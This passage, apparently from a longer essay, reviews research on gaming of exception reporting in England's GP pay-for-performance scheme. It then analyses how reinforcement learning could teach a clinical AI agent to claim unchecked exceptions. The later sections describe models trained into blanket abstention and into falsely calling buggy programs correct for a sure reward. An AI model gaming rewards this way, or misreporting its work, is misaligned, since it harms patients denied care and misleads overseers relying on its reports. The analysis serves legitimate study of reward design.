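The type of care probably matters too. The current COPD indicator rewards a yearly review that includes an assessment of breathlessness, so the patient has to take part. The current smoking indicators reward recording whether patients smoke and offering support to those who do, which practices can do more easily for almost every patient. The published data cannot confirm this explanation, because the payment system does not break exceptions down by the six reasons. The 2019 change was partly meant to give better information about why patients were missing out on care, but the national figures still don't provide it.

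Exclusions can distort the count even more. In an example from NHS England, a practice has 100 patients with heart disease, of whom 90 are excluded by definition, 2 have exceptions and 8 remain in the denominator. The payment system would report 92 exceptions because it does not separate exceptions from exclusions. The published statistics would report 2, a rate of 20% of the 10 patients who were not excluded.

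A change in definitions can therefore change the rate even if doctors behave as before. Suppose a practice has 100 patients aged 80 or over with high blood pressure, 20 of whom have moderate or severe frailty. Under the old rules, it claimed exceptions for 10 of those 20 and for 4 of the other 80, a rate of 14%. Since April 2026, all 20 frail patients have been excluded, so the same practice would have 4 exceptions among 80 patients, or 5%. The exclusion also depends on someone entering a frailty code. If the 84-year-old's doctor changed her code from mild to moderate frailty, the patient would leave the indicator without appearing in the published exception rate.

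The score that determines payment leaves out patients with exceptions, so it can be higher than the share of all patients who received the care. If a practice has 100 heart patients, records exceptions for 10 and treats 80, its score is 80/90, or 88.9%, although only 80% of its heart patients had the treatment. NHS England stopped publishing the percentage for all patients in 2025-26, but anyone can still calculate it from the published counts.

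### How the American categories compare

The eCQI Resource Center, in a definition updated in June 2026, lists the official American categories as "medical reasons, patient reasons, and system reasons". The first three British reasons fit these categories fairly well. An unanswered invitation might be a patient reason, but a recent registration or diagnosis does not fit neatly into any American category.

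American developers of quality measures have to define the exceptions for each measure and specify where clinicians should record them as structured data. The exceptions available can therefore be much narrower than the three categories suggest. One measure, for example, tracks how quickly hospitals treat a type of heart attack, including with a procedure to open the blocked artery. *Denominator Exclusions or Exemptions*, from the US office for health information technology (ONC), explains that the relevant codes cover only patients who refuse the procedure or for whom it is medically inappropriate. A hospital that performs the procedure late for a good, documented reason cannot use these codes.

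CMS advises developers to calculate results with and without such exceptions, and to report the proportion of exceptions alongside any results for groups. It also tells them to consider whether clinicians can influence a patient's preference. The British requirement for a recorded conversation does not rule out such influence. If a doctor dwells on a drug's side effects, more patients will probably decline it, and each refusal can still be genuine and properly recorded.

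## Did doctors misuse exception reporting?

Some British practices claimed more exceptions when they stood to earn more from them. The excess was small, and none of the main studies checked patients' notes to find out how many of the claims were false. Health researchers in Manchester found low exception rates and concluded that doctors rarely abused the system. Economists in York and Aberdeen found that practices that stood to gain claimed more exceptions than those that didn't, and called this gaming. Both findings can be right, because the two groups disagree mainly about how to interpret the extra exceptions.

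### Low rates and large differences

Tim Doran and colleagues studied 8,105 English practices in the scheme's second year, 2005/06. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008), a news summary of the study, practices excepted a median of 5.3% of patients, and exceptions accounted for an estimated 1.5% of the programme's cost. The researchers concluded that fears of widespread abuse appeared unfounded.

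A few practices can have very high exception rates even when the median is low. The editorial *Should doctors be able to exclude patients from pay-for-performance schemes?* reports that 1% of practices initially excepted more than 15% of their patients. That would be about 80 practices in England. Martin Roland, who wrote the editorial, had been a clinical adviser in the negotiations that produced the scheme. A low rate doesn't rule out misuse either, because if a practice excepts 5 patients in 100, any number of those exceptions could be unjustified.

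The differences in exception rates between practices are hard to explain. Roland reports that patients' age, sex and socioeconomic position accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. This doesn't show how much of the other 97.3% was due to dishonesty or to clinical judgement.

Suppose two neighbouring practices each have 100 patients with high blood pressure, of similar age and income. One excepts 4 patients and the other excepts 12. The second practice may measure standing blood pressure in every older patient and so find more people like the 84-year-old who gets dizzy. Or its doctors may except anyone still above target in March. Age, sex and income would not explain the difference in either case.

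Chance also affects a practice's exception rate. A practice with 50 eligible patients and an underlying rate of 5% would average two or three exceptions a year, but it could easily have none or five. The analysis also left out legitimate influences on the rate, such as how many illnesses each patient has.

Exception rates probably also depend on how hard a practice tries to reach its patients. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported that practices in Tower Hamlets, one of the poorest parts of England, had below-average exception rates. The local payer visited the practices with the highest rates and pushed practices to text patients, or phone them in their own languages, instead of only posting letters. A practice that phones its patients may need fewer exceptions for unanswered invitations.

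### What should a practice do if it is paid by a ratio?

Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008), in *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*, looked for a pattern that money would produce and patients' needs would not. They started with a model of a practice whose doctors care about their income and also about their patients:

utility = b × N + income − costs

Income depends on the ratio N / (P − E), where N is the number of patients who receive the care, P is the number the practice reports as having the condition, and E is the number it excepts. The value the doctors place on treating one more patient is b. The costs include the work of treating patients and a cost for every exception beyond those the rules allow, such as a guilty conscience or the risk of a penalty.

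The prediction follows in three steps:

1. Between the lower and upper payment thresholds, an unwarranted exception raises income. A practice will claim some if the gain is greater than the cost.
2. Above the upper threshold, another exception earns nothing and still carries the cost. The practice will claim only the exceptions its patients warrant.
3. Among practices with similar patients, those below the upper threshold should therefore have higher exception rates.

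Comparing practices within a single year would not test this, because exceptions themselves lift practices over the threshold. In 2005/06, practices above the threshold had higher exception rates, by about one percentage point. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis*, a later study of Scottish practices, also found more exceptions in practices with more points. The economists therefore sorted practices by their first-year results and compared their exceptions in the second year. By then the average price of a point had risen from £70 to £124.60, so practices that had missed the threshold had more to gain than before.

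The researchers used data from 916 Scottish practices on 65 clinical indicators, which gave 56,980 combinations of a practice and an indicator. They adjusted for patients' age, health, income and ethnicity, for how rural the area was, and for features of the practice such as its size and its doctors' ages.

In about a quarter of the combinations, the practice had been below the upper threshold in the first year. The average exception rate for these in the second year was 8.55%, and the economists estimate that it would have been 7.25% if the practices had been above the threshold. The difference of 1.3 percentage points is about 15% of the exceptions in that group. An earlier version, *Doctor Behaviour Under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2007), put the excess at 0.87% of patients, or 10.9% of exceptions. The abstract of the 2008 version still gives those older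 figures, although that version's results section does not support them.

When the economists analysed each of the 65 indicators separately, 60 showed higher exception rates after a missed threshold, and 36 of those results were statistically significant. The other five showed the opposite pattern, and they included the three indicators with the highest exception rates: beta blockers for heart disease (27.6%), flu vaccination for people with asthma (26.6%) and freedom from seizures in epilepsy (21.6%). A payer who looked for misuse by starting with the highest rates would have begun with indicators where this test found no sign of it.

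Gravelle and colleagues also reasoned that valid exceptions should depend on the patients, not the practice. They found higher exception rates in practices that had volunteered in the 1990s to hold their own budgets for hospital care and drugs, which they took as a sign that those practices were attentive to money. Rates were also higher where patients had fewer practices to choose from. This is weaker evidence, because a practice that managed a budget well may also keep better records and therefore code more of its valid exceptions.

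### What else could explain the difference?

Practices whose patients are harder to treat would miss more targets in the first year and have more valid exceptions in the second, even if nobody responded to the money. The economists adjusted for part of this. They also compared indicators within the same practice, which removes the influence of anything that affects all of a practice's indicators equally. The effect remained statistically clear but was about half as large. At the 8.55% exception rate, it implies an excess of about 0.7 percentage points, or 8% of exceptions, instead of 1.3 points.

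This version still cannot remove differences that affect only one condition. A practice that looks after a nursing home may have many frail patients with diabetes but ordinary patients with asthma. That practice would miss its diabetes targets and record more diabetes exceptions, all of them valid.

Incomplete recording is a more serious problem for the test. The model assumes that a practice above the threshold records every exception its patients warrant, but such a practice has little financial reason to do so. Suppose that in each of two practices, 8 patients in 100 warrant an exception. The practice above the threshold records 6, because it is already sure of full payment. The practice below the threshold searches its records and finds all 8. The test would count the extra two as gaming, although both are valid.

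The Scottish results are good evidence that money affected how many exceptions practices claimed, but much weaker evidence that the additional claims were false. The test could also miss some misuse, because it measures only the difference between the two groups. If practices on both sides of the threshold made the same number of false claims, for instance to save work or as a reserve, those claims would not affect the difference.

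*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* compared practices that left the scheme with practices that stayed. Those that left tended to have lower exception rates, as one would expect if payment encourages claims. They also scored lower on several indicators. The researchers could not tell from the data whether these practices had stopped making false claims or stopped recording valid ones.

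Besides claiming exceptions, a practice could improve its ratio by reporting fewer patients with a condition, which shrank the denominator. Above the upper threshold, practices instead had an incentive to report more patients, because each point was worth more when the register was larger. Practices that had been above the threshold in the first year reported about 3.5% more patients with the relevant conditions in the second year than they otherwise would have. But when the economists compared conditions within the same practice, this effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

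The same data contain evidence that doctors were not simply maximising income. Practices above the upper threshold in 2005/06 could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing any money from the scheme. The economists interpret this extra treatment as partial altruism. Some of it may have been a safety margin, since practices could not predict their final treatment rates exactly, but a practice interested only in money would have had little reason to keep one so large.

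### How staff described their own claims

Campbell, Hannon and Lester interviewed 24 general practitioners, 20 practice managers, 13 nurses and nine other staff at 27 practices for *Exception reporting in the quality and outcomes framework*. No practice had a written policy on exceptions. Most staff said their own practice claimed few exceptions, treated them as a last resort and could defend each one. They regarded exceptions as a necessary part of clinical judgement, particularly for frail older patients and those with several illnesses.

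The interviewees were less confident about other practices. A few had heard of practices misusing exceptions, and one manager believed that some did so to increase their income. Only two of the 66 people interviewed, from different practices, admitted that their own practice occasionally made an inappropriate claim. That is probably an underestimate, because people tend to describe their own conduct favourably. Second-hand stories about other practices are not a reliable measure of misuse either.

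The most useful evidence is about when practices considered exceptions. Some GPs did so throughout the year as they saw patients, but most said they focused on exceptions more towards the end of the payment year. Some practices were tidying their records. Others checked whether they had met a target and, if they hadn't, went back through the remaining patients to see whether any could have an exception. One manager described asking at that point whether it was reasonable that a patient had no exception code.

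A late search can be honest, since it may find a patient who has been on the highest tolerable dose for months. But staff search because the practice has missed a target, and they stop once it is met. One GP said that staff had not looked for patients on maximum treatment because the practice had already reached its blood pressure target. This is the incomplete recording that complicates the Scottish test. It also means that one patient could have an exception recorded while an identical patient at another practice did not, because only the first practice needed it to meet its target.

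A significant minority of the GPs said they were more likely to claim exceptions for indicators they thought were poor. Their main examples were depression, where the scheme rewarded the use of a questionnaire, and kidney disease. The rules allowed exceptions only for reasons specific to a patient, so even a real flaw in an indicator did not justify one.

The prospect of an inspection influenced most of them. They believed the local payer monitored their exception rates, and some kept claims down to avoid attention. This presumably discouraged some false claims, but it may also have discouraged valid ones. One GP complained that a practice could damage its reputation by claiming legitimate exceptions.

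### Reasons for exceptions, and patients who refused

Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2012), in *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*, obtained unpublished data on the reasons for exceptions, covering 8,229 English practices in 2008/09. The median exception rate was 4.5% across all 62 clinical indicators. Reasons were available for 37 of these:

| Reason | Share of exceptions |
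|---|---|
| Logistical, mostly a recent diagnosis or registration | 40.6% |
| Patient declined ("informed dissent") | 30.1% |
| Doctor's clinical judgement | 26.3% |

The largest group of exceptions left doctors little room for misuse, because software automatically excepted newly registered and newly diagnosed patients. But none of the 37 indicators rewarded prescribing a treatment. For treatment indicators, the national system did not distinguish a patient's refusal from a medical reason. These indicators had the highest exception rates, with a median of 10.0%, so the breakdown of reasons is missing where a doctor's judgement probably mattered most.

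Most practices recorded few refusals. The median was 0.44% of patients, though one practice in a hundred recorded more than 5.7%. Doran and colleagues interpret the low rate as a sign that patients broadly accepted the care offered. The true rate may be higher, because the system stored only one reason per patient and practices already sure of full payment had no need to record refusals.

The study also repeated the Scottish finding on a larger scale. The strongest predictor of a practice's exception rate on an indicator was whether it had missed full payment for that indicator the year before. Practices that had missed it had rates 2.3% higher on average. They also recorded more refusals, although patients have no reason to refuse more often when their practice is short of points. The doctors may have recorded refusals more carefully, or they may have been readier to count a hesitant answer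 as a refusal when it helped the practice. These practices may also have missed the target because their patients already refused more often.

Exceptions were more common for indicators that carried more points, and for those with fewer eligible patients, where each exception changes the percentage more. Both patterns are consistent with practices responding to the financial incentive. But the indicators with more points may also have been harder to meet, and the researchers treat gaming as one of several possible explanations. Larger practices also had higher exception rates, but the researchers note that these practices tend to be better organised and may be better at finding patients who should have an exception.

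The researchers estimated that exceptions added £30.8 million to English practices' earnings that year, or £3,834 for the average practice. This was 5.4% of the payment for clinical indicators. The 1.5% figure for 2005/06 was a share of the whole programme's cost, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Neither measures misuse, because both include money earned through justified exceptions.

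Two indicators accounted for more than a quarter of the £30.8 million. One paid practices to assess how severe a patient's depression was, and the other paid them to review people with psychotic illness every year. Many doctors found the depression indicator unworkable, and in 2011 the committee that advised on the scheme recommended dropping it. Much of the money may therefore have gone to practices struggling with a badly designed indicator.

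Doran and colleagues note that in a Californian payment scheme without an exception channel, some practices forced patients who did not comply with treatment off their lists. An unwarranted exception in Britain at least left the patient registered with the practice. In England, more than 100,000 people with asthma declined a review in 2008/09, and their doctors had no financial reason to pressure them or remove them from the practice list.

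### The gap between pay and care

Exceptions were only part of the reason practices could earn full payment without treating every eligible patient. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2008), in *Mind the gap!*, compared the percentage of the maximum payment that practices earned with the percentage of all eligible patients who received the care, including those with exceptions. Across 8,407 English practices and 65 indicators in 2005/06, the average gap was 13.3 percentage points. Exceptions accounted for 48% of it, or about 6.4 points. The other 6.9 points arose because the upper thresholds, at which practices earned full payment, were below 100%.

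The share of the gap due to exceptions varied widely. For beta blockers in heart disease, exceptions accounted for slightly more than half of the 48-point gap. For blood pressure control in people with hypertension, they accounted for only 5.5 points of a gap of about 26. A doctor who left a patient with hypertension above the target usually didn't need an exception, because full payment required only 70% of patients to reach the target.

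Fleetcroft and colleagues argue that payers should keep exceptions but raise the upper threshold to 100%, since doctors can already claim an exception for anyone who would not benefit. That would be sensible if payment did not affect doctors' exception claims. But with a threshold of 100%, a practice loses money for every untreated patient without an exception, so it has a financial reason to claim one for each of them.

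Smaller increases have already had this effect, according to two studies that Roland cites. When one local scheme offered GPs more money for meeting higher heart disease targets, the GPs met the targets largely by claiming more exceptions. After the national scheme raised its target for flu vaccination, the exception rate rose by 0.26% overall and by 0.5% among practices that had started the year further from the target. Some of the new exceptions may have been valid but not needed before. Either way, a payer who looked only at the scores would have overestimated how much care had improved.

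### What happened to patients with exceptions

If practices were excepting people who needed treatment, those people might do worse. *Associations between exemption and survival outcomes in the UK's primary care pay-for-performance programme* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2015) followed individual patients, whereas most earlier studies had only practice totals. It used records from 644 practices between 2006 and 2012, covering about 2.5 million people with at least one of 16 conditions, and left out logistical exceptions.

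In 2011/12, 19.8% of these patients had at least one exception code. This is much higher than the national rates of around 5%, partly because it counts every patient with a code for even one indicator and includes codes that the payment system later ignored.

Patients with exceptions were older than those without (62 against 55 on average) and had more illnesses. The odds of a clinical exception were about 4 times as high for patients with two conditions as for patients with one, and about 69 times as high for patients with four or more. Some of this is automatic, because patients with more conditions fall under more indicators and have more chances to receive a code. But the pattern is also consistent with doctors using exceptions appropriately, for complicated patients. Patients with several illnesses also refused care more often.

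Patients with exceptions were more likely to die in the following year. After adjustment for age, smoking, deprivation and the 16 conditions, the risk was 37% higher for those with a clinical exception and 20% higher for those who had declined care. Doctors may have rightly spared people near the end of life from treatment that would not help them, and some of those people may have declined it for the same reason. Some patients may also have died because they went without useful care. The adjustment could not separate these explanations, because a diagnosis such as heart failure does not show how advanced the illness is.

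For patients with diabetes, the researchers also checked whether those with exceptions had received the care anyway. On average, 48% had met the standard, but this varied greatly between indicators:

| Diabetes indicator | Patients with an exception who met the standard |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure measured | 80% |
| Blood sugar under moderate control | 60% |
| Blood sugar under tight control | 29% |
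| Drug treatment for early kidney damage | 8% |

A doctor who measures a patient's blood pressure despite an exception has not abandoned that patient, which offers some reassurance that an exception code does not end care. However, patients sometimes met a blood sugar or blood pressure target without any change in treatment, so the figures do not measure how much effort practices made.

The 48% is not a rate of false claims, because a patient may decline a test in May and agree to it in October, and both records would be accurate. Kontopantelis and colleagues suggest that a high share of clinical exceptions among patients who later meet the standard could mean that doctors use such exceptions too freely. But these exceptions earned nothing, because the patients counted as successes anyway. Any misuse that earned money would be among the other 52%, and the study did not assess whether those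 exceptions were justified.

### How much misuse, and what invited it?

The firmest estimate comes from Scotland in 2005/06. In the quarter of cases where practices had missed the upper threshold the year before, roughly 8% to 15% of exceptions appear to have been made in response to payment. If the cases were of similar size, this averages 0.2 to 0.3 extra exceptions per 100 patients across all cases. Some of these were probably valid claims that practices would otherwise not have recorded. Proven misuse is therefore even smaller and consists mainly of two admissions in interviews.

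Much more misuse could have gone undetected. Doran and colleagues found little evidence of widespread fraud in earlier work, but they note that local payers varied in how often and how thoroughly they checked, so low-level misuse could have escaped notice. Roland concludes that there is some evidence of gaming but that it does not appear to be on a large scale. That seems fair for the kind of gaming these studies could measure. But comparing practices above and below a threshold would not reveal a practice that excepted difficult patients every year, whether or not it needed the points.

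Several features of the rules made strategic exclusion easy. Practices could see how far they were from a target while they could still claim exceptions, so they knew which claims would pay. Some of the permitted reasons were also open to interpretation. Diabetes on the Net, a site for health professionals, advised that practices could reasonably argue that a significant number of patients were on the "maximal tolerated medication" but still short of the blood sugar target. It told practices to record their reasoning in case an assessor challenged it. Another trade publication, Healthcare Leader, ran an article titled *Effective exception reporting can help practices to avoid missing out on vital QOF points*. Neither recommended making false claims, but both treated exceptions partly as a matter of income.

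The person who judged whether an exception was warranted worked for the practice that gained from it. Non-clinical staff often entered the codes for patients who had refused or had not answered three invitations, while GPs decided the cases that needed clinical judgement. The payment system recorded at most a broad reason for each exception, so an inspector had to read the practice's notes to find out why a patient had not received a drug.

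## Why would training teach an agent to claim exceptions?

British practices could work out which exception claims would earn them money, but an AI agent can learn to claim exceptions without that calculation, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well. If an unchecked claim scores better than an attempt to treat a difficult patient, training will tend to produce more claims. A simple model shows when that happens.

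### When a claim pays better than treatment

Suppose a clinical decision agent has two options for each patient. It can follow the guideline, which earns 1 if the patient reaches the target and costs a penalty, λ, if the patient misses it. Or it can claim an exception, which earns a fixed amount, e, and nobody checks the claim. If the patient has a probability q of reaching the target under guideline care, following the guideline earns on average:

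q × 1 − (1 − q) × λ = (1 + λ)q − λ

A claim pays better when this average is below e, which happens when:

q < (λ + e) / (1 + λ)

If claims receive no reward (e = 0), the threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.75 at λ = 3. A reward of 0.2 per claim raises the thresholds to 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula does not include whether the exception is valid. Validity would affect the reward only if somebody checked the claim, or if the reward also counted harm from treatment, such as a fall. Training without checks therefore rewards the agent for claiming exceptions for patients who will probably miss the target.

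A harsher penalty for missing the target also increases claims. A developer might raise λ to make the agent try harder, but if the agent can't treat patients any better, this only lowers the average reward for treatment. The table shows the average reward for following the guideline for four invented patients, with e = 0. A claim gets a higher reward whenever that number is negative.

| Patient | Chance of reaching target | Valid exception? | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
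|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust 81-year-old | 95% | No | 0.9, treat | 0.8, treat | 0.5, treat |
| 84-year-old who gets dizzy | 80% | Yes | 0.6, treat | 0.2, treat | −1.0, claim |
| Man who needs several drugs | 65% | No | 0.3, treat | −0.4, claim | −2.5, claim |
| Man who forgets his tablets | 40% | No | −0.2, claim | −1.4, claim | −5.0, claim |

The 84-year-old has a valid reason for an exception, but she isn't difficult in this sense, because a third drug would probably bring her sitting blood pressure below the target. At λ = 1 and λ = 3, the agent earns more by giving her the drug. The man who forgets his tablets would benefit from treatment, perhaps with a simpler schedule, but the agent earns more by claiming an exception for him. At λ = 9, the agent earns more by claiming an exception for the 84-year-old, but it also earns more by claiming exceptions for both men.

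Raising the reward for claims has the same drawback. At λ = 1, e would have to exceed 0.6 before claiming an exception for the 84-year-old brought a higher reward than giving the drug. The agent would then gain from claiming an exception for anyone with a chance below 80%.

Many patients with several illnesses are both hard to treat and better off with an exception to the guidelines. An agent that claimed exceptions based only on how hard a case was would therefore make many valid claims, and a reviewer could easily mistake this for good judgement.

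A scheme that pays by percentage penalizes misses even if it has no explicit penalty. In a practice with 70 of 100 patients at target, adding a patient who reaches the target raises the score by about 0.3 percentage points, and adding one who misses it lowers the score by about 0.7. A miss therefore lowers the score about 2.3 times as much as a success raises it. English practices have an even stronger incentive to claim exceptions than the agent in this model, because they still get credit if an excepted patient reaches the target, whereas the agent gives up that chance.

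### The same payoffs in research on abstention

Researchers have used the same payoffs to train language models to abstain, usually by answering "I don't know" when they would probably be wrong. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and abstaining earns 0, so a model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ). This is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input. None of the experiments described in this section involved patients or exception claims.

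*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes letting developers set λ to match the stakes, for example 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, which may be sensible for a diagnosis because a wrong answer can be dangerous. With an exception channel, the same setting would reward an agent for claiming an exception for every patient with less than a 99% chance of reaching the target.

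Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, analysed the case where abstaining earns a positive reward, as when e is above 0. A wrong answer carries no penalty in their set-up, so the best rule is to abstain once the expected reward for continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. They tested this rule on existing models, using a small added network to estimate the chance of success as the model worked. One model, Phi-3, solved 16% of a set of olympiad maths problems. When it abstained on 90% of them, it solved 64% of the rest.

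This is useful in a maths assistant because the user sees fewer wrong answers. But a clinical agent scored like a British practice could raise its percentage in the same way without treating any patient better.

### Why training can go past the threshold

Training adjusts one set of internal parameters in many small steps, and a step that changes the response to one question also changes the response to others. The formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that the agent weighs up each patient separately. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a model drifts towards refusing every question, including those it can answer.

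Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be its tendency to answer, on a scale where 0 means a probability of 50%. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, called a KL penalty, which should act as an anchor. If v₀ is the original tendency and β is the strength of the anchor, training pushes v by an amount proportional to:

a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

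The factor in front of the square brackets multiplies both the average reward for answering and the pull of the anchor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. A model that almost never answers produces almost no correct answers for training to reinforce, and the same factor weakens the anchor that should pull it back.

This fading would do little damage if the model had a separate v for each question. The easy questions would push their own v up, the hard ones would push theirs down, and with a weak anchor the model would end up close to Chow's rule. Che and colleagues prove that there is no collapse in that case. For a collapse, three conditions have to hold together:

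- Answering every question loses points on average, because the model's average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The questions share an internal signal with a limited range, so hard questions can drag down the tendency to answer easy ones.
- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

A developer who watched only the reward curve would think that training was going well even as the agent learned to claim an exception for every patient. Suppose an agent trains on 80 patients with a 30% chance of reaching the target and 20 with a 90% chance, at λ = 3 and e = 0. Its average reward per patient is −1.32 if it follows the guideline for everyone, 0.12 if it treats only the 20 easier patients, and 0 if it claims an exception for everyone. Moving from the first policy to the last therefore achieves 92% of the possible improvement in reward.

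### Models that stopped answering questions they could solve

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using short factual questions. With a penalty of 4.5, answering was worthwhile only above about 82% accuracy. Four-fifths of the training questions were hard for the model (15% to 35% accuracy), and the rest were easy (at least 90%). Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering easy questions not used in training fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs.

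The model still had the knowledge. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it got 94% to 97% right. In control runs, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones, which is good evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse.

A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, although its average probability of answering the easy questions reached only 65%. The theory predicts that a model can escape eventually, but the researchers ran the larger model only once. They also chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and both models come from the same family. The experiments show that collapse can happen, but not how often it would in ordinary training.

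Other researchers have trained models to abstain without a collapse. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, used λ = 1 and improved abstention while largely preserving accuracy. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because the penalty was so mild that answering everything may not have lost points on that training data. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" and avoids it by training in two stages, first exploring what the model can answer and then turning its remaining wrong answers into abstentions. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that adding a reward for a safe fallback alone made training brittle, but they still trained models that fell back selectively.

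Some of these solutions would backfire with exception claims. Pan and colleagues have the model attempt each question several times, then encourage abstention if most of its answers are wrong and discourage it if most are right. The same adjustment would encourage exception claims for patients who are merely hard to treat, because difficulty is a good reason to say "I don't know" but not to claim an exception.

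### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers while training a model on grade-school arithmetic problems. The model, also a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 70.1% of the problems right when it answered, so answering and abstaining had the same expected reward at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the problems in a separate test set. The table shows what it did after 100 training steps.

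| Penalty | Compared with break-even | Accuracy at which answering pays | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | One quarter | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 times | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 times | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | Four times | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At four times the break-even penalty, the model abstained even on problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Below break-even, it still answered most of the problems on which its success rate was too low to make answering worthwhile. In both cases, it moved towards answering nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending mostly on how the penalty compared with its average accuracy, rather than applying the threshold to each problem separately.

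If exception claims work the same way, an agent might not learn to claim exceptions only for difficult patients. If most patients in training are healthy, it might claim almost no exceptions, even for the few patients who need one. It might instead claim them for almost everybody, including patients it could easily treat, if enough patients are difficult and the penalty is harsh.

The run at 1.25 times break-even is the exception to the pattern. Answering lost points at first, but the model kept answering because its accuracy on the training problems passed 75% within 40 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between getting better and giving up. At four times break-even, the model stopped answering after its accuracy had reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other, short of the 90% needed. A harsh penalty can therefore make a model stop answering before practice has made it accurate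 enough to gain points by answering.

### A false claim that always pays

"I don't know" is a fairly honest answer when a model would probably be wrong. Another experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov tested something closer to a false exception claim. They showed two models short computer programs, half of which contained a bug. Calling a program correct earned a reward of 0.3, whether or not the program had a bug. Calling it buggy earned more, but only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail. A model could therefore be sure of a reward if it falsely called a buggy program correct.

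Before this training, the two models identified 66% and 65% of the buggy programs. The researchers then set the reward so that looking for a bug earned, on average, 95% as much as making the false statement. After 100 training steps, the models identified 0% and 3%. When the reward for looking for a bug was twice the reward for the false statement, they identified 74% and 66%.

Raising the reward further caused the opposite error. When looking for a bug earned three times as much, the models found most of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. In a clinical scheme, a very large reward for reaching the target could likewise lead an agent to treat patients who should have an exception, such as the 84-year-old.

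The models may still have been able to tell true statements from false ones. The researchers checked this in a similar experiment with logic puzzles. Before training the model, they fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity to separate the two kinds of puzzle. After training, the model gave the same answer to nearly every puzzle, but the classifier still ranked them well (0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An agent that claims exceptions for nearly everyone might therefore still hold information about which patients warrant one.

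### When training replaces the penalty

A common training method, GRPO, has the model produce a group of answers to the same question and scores each one against the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of the group's scores. Che and colleagues show that this step can erase the penalty the developer chose.

Suppose that seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. If the answer is correct, the scores are one 1 and seven 0s, and the answer's adjusted score is about +2.65. If it is wrong and the penalty is 9, the scores are one −9 and seven 0s. The answer's deviation from the average and the spread of the scores are both nine times as large, so the adjusted score is about −2.65. A penalty of 1 or 100 would give the same result. Training then behaves as if the penalty were 1, and the threshold moves to 0.5.

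This applies when the model gives fewer than about one answer per group. When answers are more common, dividing by the spread changes how fast the model learns but not the threshold. At a penalty of 4.5, a model that has almost stopped answering would learn to answer questions that it gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, although the developer meant it to abstain on them. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division in their experiments, partly because it can move the break-even point.

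With exception claims, the reward e would disappear in the same way. If seven responses claim an exception and one treats the patient, it would matter only whether treating scored higher or lower than claiming, not by how much. A developer who had set λ = 3 and e = 0.2 could end up with an agent whose threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.8. This would reduce the number of claims, but the agent's choice would still depend on the patient's chance of reaching the target rather than on whether the exception was valid.

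### Separating confidence from the decision

The solution that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and also report its confidence, c, as a number between 0 and 1. Its reward combines a payment for being correct with a score for the confidence report:

1 − (Y − c)²

Here Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. On average, the model scores best by reporting its true chance of being right. The developer applies the threshold only after training, by withholding low-confidence answers. The model gives an answer and a report every time, so training always has examples to learn from.

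A model can get full marks on the confidence score by always answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence, so training must also reward correct answers. The researchers show that this reward has to carry more weight than the confidence score to remove the incentive to answer wrongly.

In the small model, this training raised the share of questions above the confidence threshold from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. In the single run with the larger model, the share reached 98% and accuracy reached 94%. The researchers measured confidence from the model's internal activity, so they did not test whether the training would work with confidence stated in words.

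In a clinical version, the agent would have to report the probability that an exception is valid. If it instead reported its confidence that the patient would reach the target, the developer would again be selecting patients by difficulty. Training would need cases in which somebody had judged whether an exception was valid. A panel like the one in Chicago that reviewed doctors' exceptions could supply these judgements, but it would also have to review patients for whom nobody had claimed an exception.

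### Stated reasons and late rewards

The threshold formula also applies to exception claims because it depends only on the payoffs. The collapse could happen with exception claims too if the same conditions hold, but two differences make this less certain.

An exception claim needs a reason, such as a side effect or a patient's refusal, whereas "I don't know" doesn't. This might slow the increase in claims during training, because a model that rarely produces an acceptable reason will rarely be rewarded for claiming an exception. But if any plausible reason earns the reward, training won't favour true reasons over false ones. The abstention experiments can't show which effect would be stronger, since none of them asked the model to justify abstaining.

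The reward for treating a patient also arrives late. A program can mark an arithmetic answer immediately, but a blood pressure drug takes weeks to show its effect, and a payment scheme may not count the result until the end of the year. A claim can earn its reward at once. If training gives later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a factor d below 1, a claim pays better when:

q < (λ + e/d) / (1 + λ)

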